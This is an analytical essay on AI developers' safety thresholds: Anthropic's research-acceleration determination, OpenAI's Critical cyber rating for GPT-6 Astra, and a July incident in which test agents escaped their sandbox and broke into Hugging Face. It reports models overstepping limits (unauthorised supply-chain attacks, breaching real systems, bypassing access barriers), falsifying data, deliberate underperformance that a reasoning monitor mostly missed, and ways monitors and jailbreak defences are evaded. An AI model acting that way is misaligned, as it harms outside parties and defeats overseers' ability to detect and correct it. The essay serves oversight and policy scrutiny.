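The speed-up of 2024 also shows how hard it is to attribute faster progress to AI. According to Epoch AI, three of the four measures of capability it examined had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People had found this better way of training and using models, and AI systems were not yet doing much of the research, but a test that counted only points would still have recorded a near-doubling in 2024. The index could also miss a speed-up caused by AI if the growth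 of computing power slowed at the same time, because the score would keep rising at its old pace. Scores of OpenAI's models are poor evidence of what Claude does for research at Anthropic.

The test also detects a speedup only after the company has been working at the faster pace for months. Suppose the pace doubles on 1 January from 15 to 30 points a year. By the end of March, the best model is only 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 points ahead of the old trend. Epoch's estimate for one leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of that size could easily be measurement error. The gap would take about half a year to exceed the width of that range, and longer to do so in public, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

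A company can reduce the delay by scoring its unreleased models, as Anthropic does with its own version of the index. But a broad index can miss gains in AI research ability, which matters most here. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that an internal model known as Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model substitutes for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 did much better than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. thezvi guesses that Anthropic had not given Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, a company could build a model that excels at AI research and see hardly any change in the index until that model's work improved later models.

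### Anthropic's evidence before November

Anthropic's early evidence came partly from asking staff what its models could do. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 risk report about AI research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and indicators that would change earlier. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully.

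In September Anthropic published a measure that does change earlier, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised Claude when it led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how they judge it.

Neither route to the threshold follows from that figure. Claude would have to be able to do all the research to replace the staff, and even then the work might cost too much. The effect on the pace is also limited. If the 26% refers to the time that people would have needed, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went on as before, research would speed up by a factor of

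1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

which is well short of 2. Claude also helps people with the work it does not lead, so the true speed-up can be larger, but the index doesn't measure that help. Its steep rise is more informative than its level. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will not be much harder to hand over than the early ones, and six months of data can't establish that.

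Anthropic's direct estimates of the pace came close to a doubling. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and in September it again reported no sustained doubling. It was fairly confident that something other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

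| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators; METR got 1.97 from the private version |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September) | At least 1.5 | As reported by thezvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Before METR added newer internal models |
| METR's investigation (November) | 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models |

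The estimates rest on different data, so they do not rise steadily. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so it matters little that 1.97 is the lower number. Better arithmetic could not have produced a clear verdict from these figures, and someone had to decide which mistake would be worse.

### What METR found in November

METR published its investigation on 5 November. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In other words, Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to METR as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

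METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This satisfies the condition that AI should plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling. But it creates a difficulty for the comparison with a world in which AI contributes little to research. Take the old pace as 1 and the new pace as 2. If AI supplies 0.8 of the additional 1, the pace without it would now be 1.2, and the actual pace is only

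2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. On that reading Anthropic would need a pace of 2.4 to meet the threshold. METR's estimate is too rough to settle the question, but it shows that a company can double its pace, owe most of the increase to AI and still not have doubled its pace *because of* AI.

METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent more progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

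People who read the same evidence disagreed about what it meant for the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own view rather than the investigators' joint verdict, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its responsible scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

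### What Anthropic triggered

Anthropic gave its answer five days later in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On the eve of the share sale, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its responsible scaling policy. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic stated that it had determined that it met the threshold for AI-assisted research "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

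The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The two documents are compatible because an expected doubling can meet the threshold even if no existing model has caused one. Anthropic therefore triggered the pace-of-progress route on the basis of a forecast.

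The prospectus had changed in stages:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that this had in fact happened in the past. The filing also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

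Clear measurements are available only after months of faster progress, so acting on a forecast serves the same purpose as a safety margin. This counts in favour of the current wording.

The weakness of Anthropic's determination is that outsiders cannot check the forecast behind it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It had removed forecasts for future models from METR's public report, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the material could help other developers move faster. So readers cannot tell whether Anthropic made the determination too early, too late or about on time.

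Anthropic disclosed this determination in a prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. That makes it more credible than a promise in a blog post. But a company about to sell shares also has a reason to disclose any danger that might later materialise, so that investors can't complain that they weren't told. The determination may therefore reflect legal caution as well as a scientific forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

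### What follows from meeting it

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it put a defined set of safeguards on a named model, but it took no equivalent step when the research threshold was met. In the filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Anthropic had rewritten its commitments earlier in the year to remove the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and meeting the threshold now leads mainly to plans, reports and outside review.

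Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. It calls this state "eyes on everything". This addresses the risk, described in the prospectus, that AI might do so much of the work that no person or group could understand or control parts of it. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of whether its models have harmful aims, using both adversarial tests and study of the models' internal workings. As with biological weapons, it does not promise to act alone on its stronger recommendations for the whole industry.

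Anthropic had already completed one of the related plans, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its filters and compared it with the results of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. But the system tests filters against biological weapons, so it does little to keep automated research under control.

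On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive announced measures aimed more directly at the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but argues that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the essay, describes two steps Anthropic took on its own. The company delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

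Amodei called the rule an experiment. How much its 14-day wait slows research depends on how often such models appear. METR identified three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. If a new model arrives every month or two, the wait covers roughly a quarter to a half of each interval. It slows research by less than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model, and alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work.

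Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to improve protection against theft of the model's weights. That delay cannot have been a response to the determination of 10 November, which came later, although Anthropic may have expected to reach the threshold. It does suggest that the company was willing to slow down for the sake of security. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the day trading began, Amodei compared the policy to driving at 90 miles an hour when 200 was possible. In his comparison, the speed had been 60 before AI began to help, so a company that holds itself to 90 is still going faster than it used to. The policy doesn't specify what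 speed would be too high.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI sets different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months.

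The High level is close to the reading that Anthropic rejected, because it concerns help to individual researchers and requires no change in the overall pace. It should therefore give earlier warning than a doubling of that pace would. But it is hard to test, because nobody has measured how much a good assistant helps, and a researcher who already has nine helpers would gain little from a tenth.

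The Critical level lies far beyond Anthropic's threshold. Using the same made-up rates as before, five years of progress in one would multiply effective compute by

9⁵ ≈ 59,000

where Anthropic's doubling gives 81. The sustained fivefold pace is also something OpenAI has to observe, so by the time the company could confirm it, models might have moved on by more than a year's worth of ordinary progress. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could give earlier notice, but it requires an ability that Anthropic's doubling does not. A company whose research ran at two or three times its former pace would be over Anthropic's line and still short of the speed that OpenAI calls Critical.

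OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold comes much sooner but requires much less. Which policy would do more to keep risk low depends on how quickly progress accelerates from two to five times the old pace. If that takes years, OpenAI has time to prepare for its stricter rule. If it takes months, Anthropic's earlier threshold is more useful, provided that the company takes substantial action on reaching it.

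## OpenAI's cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical level to cyberattacks, not AI research. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. Thresholds and tests only matter if the company acts on them, and this case shows whether crossing a threshold brings an adequate response.

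### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. It must also have such safeguards while developing a Critical model, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even if no customer uses it.

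The cybersecurity definitions use two technical terms. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a flaw in software, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

- High: OpenAI uses this level for models that can develop working zero-day exploits to attack well-defended systems remotely, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites.
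- Critical: with no help from a person, the model can discover flaws and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many hardened critical systems in actual use. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A model can reach High by helping a skilled attacker, but to reach Critical it must do the work alone. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

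OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize" either, so nobody can check a release against a stated level of risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, but the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. Leadership may release even a Critical model if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

### Seven months from High to Critical

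OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, with the specialised programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called this a precaution in the model's system card. In March, it extended the same approach to a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was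 preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the danger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had also paused some training after a security incident in July.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch Astra could do defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but would not create exploits. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to vetted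 defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### How strong the evidence for Critical was

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

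Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have memorized old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and exploited two unreported flaws.

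Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, of which there were only seven. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't show that Astra was incapable of successfully attacking such targets.

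Two hardened targets broken in a laboratory are arguably not "many". A company that wanted to keep the rating at High could have cited that word and Irregular's result. OpenAI called the model Critical anyway, which is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

### Whether the response came in time

OpenAI had its safeguards for customers in place before it released Astra, but its protections during development came later than the framework implies. Astra's abilities existed before the August tests revealed them, so OpenAI had been working with a possibly Critical model before it introduced the full set of controls. It had already tightened training and testing after the July incident, but it announced the encryption and stricter isolation only after the finding.

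A company that waits for a test result before it starts building safeguards can't avoid such a gap. OpenAI prepared for the High level by planning as though every new model might reach it. It could have made the same assumption about Critical once its models were High. Instead, the test that raised the alarm gave no advance notice, and neither did Google DeepMind's biological weapons alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

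Outside testers also had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI spent 27 days strengthening its protections after the August warning, but it released Astra before the outside checks it had promised were complete.

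### Whether the safeguards fit the threat

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Someone might use it for an attack, or it might take harmful action without being asked. The disasters OpenAI considered were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars.

OpenAI has several safeguards against deliberate misuse. It trains Astra to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers check conversations for dangerous material and, in higher-risk uses, check the model's internal activity for warning signs. If a classifier flags something, a second model examines it and can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

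OpenAI relies mainly on training to prevent Astra itself from taking unauthorised actions. It has also added a monitor that reads the model's actions and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, and can pause a task that looks seriously wrong. This approach suits the threat better than filtering users' requests would, because no user has made a harmful request.

OpenAI discloses several gaps in its monitoring. The monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra can do damage before the monitor intervenes. One of OpenAI's APIs has no such monitoring because, according to OpenAI, Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Another accepts requests without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI checks these requests one at a time but cannot join them into a complete record or stop the work automatically.

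None of these filters would help against someone who stole the weights and ran a private copy. Protection against theft is the part of OpenAI's response that outsiders can judge least well. OpenAI describes encryption, access controls and network isolation, but it gives no results from attempts to steal the weights and does not say which attackers it expects to keep out. Anthropic at least names the attackers that its ASL-3 security is meant to stop.

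### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the result covers only one layer of the product's defenses. Automated attackers had also developed the prompts against older models, and an attacker who adapts to Astra might do better.

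A refusal rate above 90% still leaves room for persistence. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Now suppose that the classifiers stop 95% of what gets past the model's training, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%, but someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 35% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore needs to detect accounts that keep trying, as well as refuse individual requests. One success may not be enough for a serious attack, which usually takes many steps.

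The red-teaming came closer to testing the finished product. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures, which it was still testing at release. Four private organisations also attacked the model through an interface that showed them which safeguard had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

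This is close to Stein-Perlman's proposal for making safeguard promises checkable, and more than most policies commit a company to. But OpenAI does not report how long the four organisations worked or how much effort it would have regarded as enough. Finding nothing serious is much stronger evidence after six months of testing than after a week. In the system card, OpenAI also rates the reasoning monitor as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5, an older and less capable model, so this safeguard had apparently not improved as the models became more dangerous.

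In tests that involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The ordinary restrictions evidently work against people who ask openly, but a lot depends on vetting who gets Daybreak Blue. An attacker who took over a trusted account would get past most of the restrictions on this kind of work without a jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model and requires extra account security from individual members who want to use Daybreak Blue.

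### The UK tests and what they show about the product

Several tests compared how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behave when they meet an obstacle or an opportunity to cheat.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a safety check that blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
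| Receives a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Carries out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation | UK AISI | Less often | More often |

Astra behaved better in the first five tests and worse in the last. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. UK AISI gave the model a hard security exercise. Earlier attempts at it had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real systems were at risk.

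UK AISI ran an early version of this test before release. Astra took malicious action outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, but users often don't state the limits of a task. Astra often asked for permission before acting, and in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

On 28 September, UK AISI published a new evaluation in which Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The early results in OpenAI's system card gave no figures for other models.

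Both sets of findings can be right. OpenAI's planted targets were part of the test equipment, whereas UK AISI simulated outside software projects, and a model may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to do the same for outside projects. Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might complete more attacks partly because it fails less often when it tries. The comparison therefore mixes willingness with skill. Socket, which sells software security, accepts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests, but argues that this does not show it will reliably stay within its limits elsewhere. The UK result supports that argument.

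When testers switch a model's safeguards off, their results do not show how often the released product would carry out an attack. OpenAI describes an earlier UK AISI test in which the institute switched off a model's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability. To get from such a result to a rate for the product, an assessor also needs to know what share of the attacks the safeguards would stop in time:

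rate in the product = rate without safeguards × share that the safeguards miss

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards carries out an attack in 30% of runs. Safeguards that stopped 90% of the attacks would lower the rate to 3%, and safeguards that stopped 99% would lower it to 0.3%. To lower it to one in 1,000 runs, they would have to stop about 99.7%. Nobody has published the share of attacks that Astra's safeguards stop. UK AISI's findings also apply only to a situation it designed to provoke this behaviour, and ordinary tasks would rarely resemble that situation.

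A test without safeguards is still relevant to the product because it shows how much the safeguards must prevent and what a thief could do with the model if the weights leaked. It is also a fair test of OpenAI's argument, because the company treats the model's training as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer that cannot replace it. The UK tests suggest that the training is less reliable as a protection than OpenAI's own results imply.

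Some people, including researchers who test models, also use them with the filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test, run with some filters disabled and with internet access, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

The largest uncertainty is whether Astra knew that the UK scenarios were simulated. It often considered the possibility and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are much less worrying. But UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits. The same doubt weakens the good results in the table. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested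 in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Getting around the safeguards, or relaxing them

The misalignment monitor works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, for instance in alternating upper and lower case, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. UK AISI found that Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

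OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. In one test, however, merely learning that its reasoning was monitored led Astra to write much less of it. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did far better and caught every attack on the planted target. The weakness therefore matters most for misbehaviour that looks innocent from the outside, such as deliberately doing badly in a test.

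OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is a reason for caution about the thresholds that OpenAI says Astra did not reach, which are Critical for biological weapons and High for AI research. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back in those tests, but it has lost part of its ability to detect this. The result gives no reason to doubt the cyber verdict, because Astra reached the top level there.

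The company promises not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so an outsider could not tell whether the next model had exceeded it.

OpenAI can also relax the safeguards itself. It expected them to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company plans to reduce these interruptions and widen access. That is reasonable if the filters become more accurate, but customers' complaints will push OpenAI to do so even if the filters don't improve. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.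 But because customers use Astra online and don't hold a copy, OpenAI can quickly tighten the restrictions or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI has a good case that it did. The company found a dangerous ability before release and told the public within a day. It treated its uncertainty as a reason to act, stopped work that lacked the required protection and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It then built new safeguards, had outsiders attack them and held back the strongest cyber functions. It also published results that count against the model, including the loss of monitorability and UK AISI's early findings. No rule forced a release decision of this kind earlier in the year, because no OpenAI model had been Critical, but once one was, the rule changed what the company did.

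The two days between the announcement and the release are weaker evidence of haste than they seem. OpenAI had started preparing by 7 August at the latest, and it could have lengthened the gap by declaring Astra Critical earlier while doing the same work.

The two days matter more for outside scrutiny. The system card, which contains most of the evidence on the safeguards, came out on the day of the release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the designation as a significant escalation in the safeguards that OpenAI needs, yet nobody outside the company and its chosen testers could examine those safeguards before customers had the model. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its protections were sufficient, so the public had no time to debate the protections after learning of the designation and before OpenAI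 declared them sufficient.

The case against release is that OpenAI defined Critical as a source of unprecedented danger, then judged in under four weeks, by a standard with no numerical threshold, that it had reduced that danger enough. One of the new protections it introduced with Astra relies partly on reading the model's reasoning, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's answer is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitor should have less to catch. The later UK result weakens that answer for at least one serious kind of attack.

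The public record is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI followed its procedure than that the safeguards were sufficient. A first month without a severe attack adds very little evidence that they were. Even if the safeguards left a 10% chance of a severe attack each year, the chance of none in a given month would be about 99%.

### The evidence that would decide

The most useful new evidence would come from repeating UK AISI's supply-chain test on the released product with every safeguard on. If OpenAI is right, the safeguards should stop nearly all the attacks before they do damage. If more than a small fraction succeeded, OpenAI would have released Astra without adequate protection against its unauthorised actions. UK AISI's follow-up work on simulation would help interpret either result, because it should show whether Astra attacks when it believes the targets are real.

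For deliberate misuse, the decisive figure is how much effort a skilled team needs to get most of Astra's cyber ability out of the ordinary product. OpenAI would have to report this effort in hours or cost, along with the level it had chosen as sufficient before testing began. The safeguards would meet Stein-Perlman's standard if the team needed as much time and expertise as the attack would take without AI, but not if it succeeded in a few days.

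OpenAI has published only a summary of its safeguards report, because the full version could help attackers, and it has not published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The full report and the recommendation would show how the company reached its decision. An independent reviewer could read both in confidence and report whether the group had reservations, whether the leadership overrode any of them, and which bad test results would have led OpenAI to postpone the release.

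## The Hugging Face intrusion and what policies leave uncovered

Weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, other OpenAI models broke into an outside company. No customer was involved, and the public could not use the model mainly responsible. A policy can have sensible thresholds and still miss an event like this if its rules don't cover the stage when the harm occurs, the kind of risk involved or the relevant ability.

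### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model used only inside OpenAI and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was not involved, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Help Net Security.

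OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests so that the test would measure their full ability. It had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and it called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and the account of someone using another service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

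Anthropic then said its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Whether a test counts as deployment

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned of this gap 18 months earlier. Testing a model before release does nothing to catch misbehavior during training or while the company's own staff are using it. METR pointed out that governments require strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results.

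Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did apply before release, but its requirements varied by stage. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needed strong security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had treated its leading models as High for cybersecurity since early 2026, so these requirements presumably applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the framework does not specify whether a test counts as deployment, or how much use is large-scale.

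OpenAI could have brought the research model under the framework in two other ways. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI also promised to assess a model partway through development if its forecasts suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release. Both routes depend on the company's judgement, and OpenAI promised to publish results only for "major deployments", so outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI had assessed the model that caused most of the trouble.

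OpenAI's testing for dangerous abilities makes this gap more serious. Under the framework, testers are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and the best available tools. This is good elicitation, but it means the least restrained version of a model runs at a stage for which the framework has few explicit rules.

OpenAI had foreseen this danger, so the wording was only part of the problem. The framework warned that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. The required security controls for High models included isolating workloads and having staff on call at all hours. An appendix suggested testing whether models could get through easier versions of OpenAI's own barriers, but OpenAI offered the appendix as a set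 of examples, not a checklist. An assessor reading the framework in June would have seen that it identified the danger, but could not have known how well the barriers worked.

In August OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were the internal use of frontier models and frontier runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks). It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compared the result to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

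### What a model can do and what it does

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure ability, but the harm in July also depended on what the agents chose to do with it. Equally able models can differ greatly in what they choose to do.

Suppose that one model tries to leave its test environment once in 10,000 runs and another does so once in 100. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attempt is

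1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

for the first model, while for the second it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

A capability evaluation would rate both models equally. The same arithmetic shows why a rare tendency matters more as a company runs more agents.

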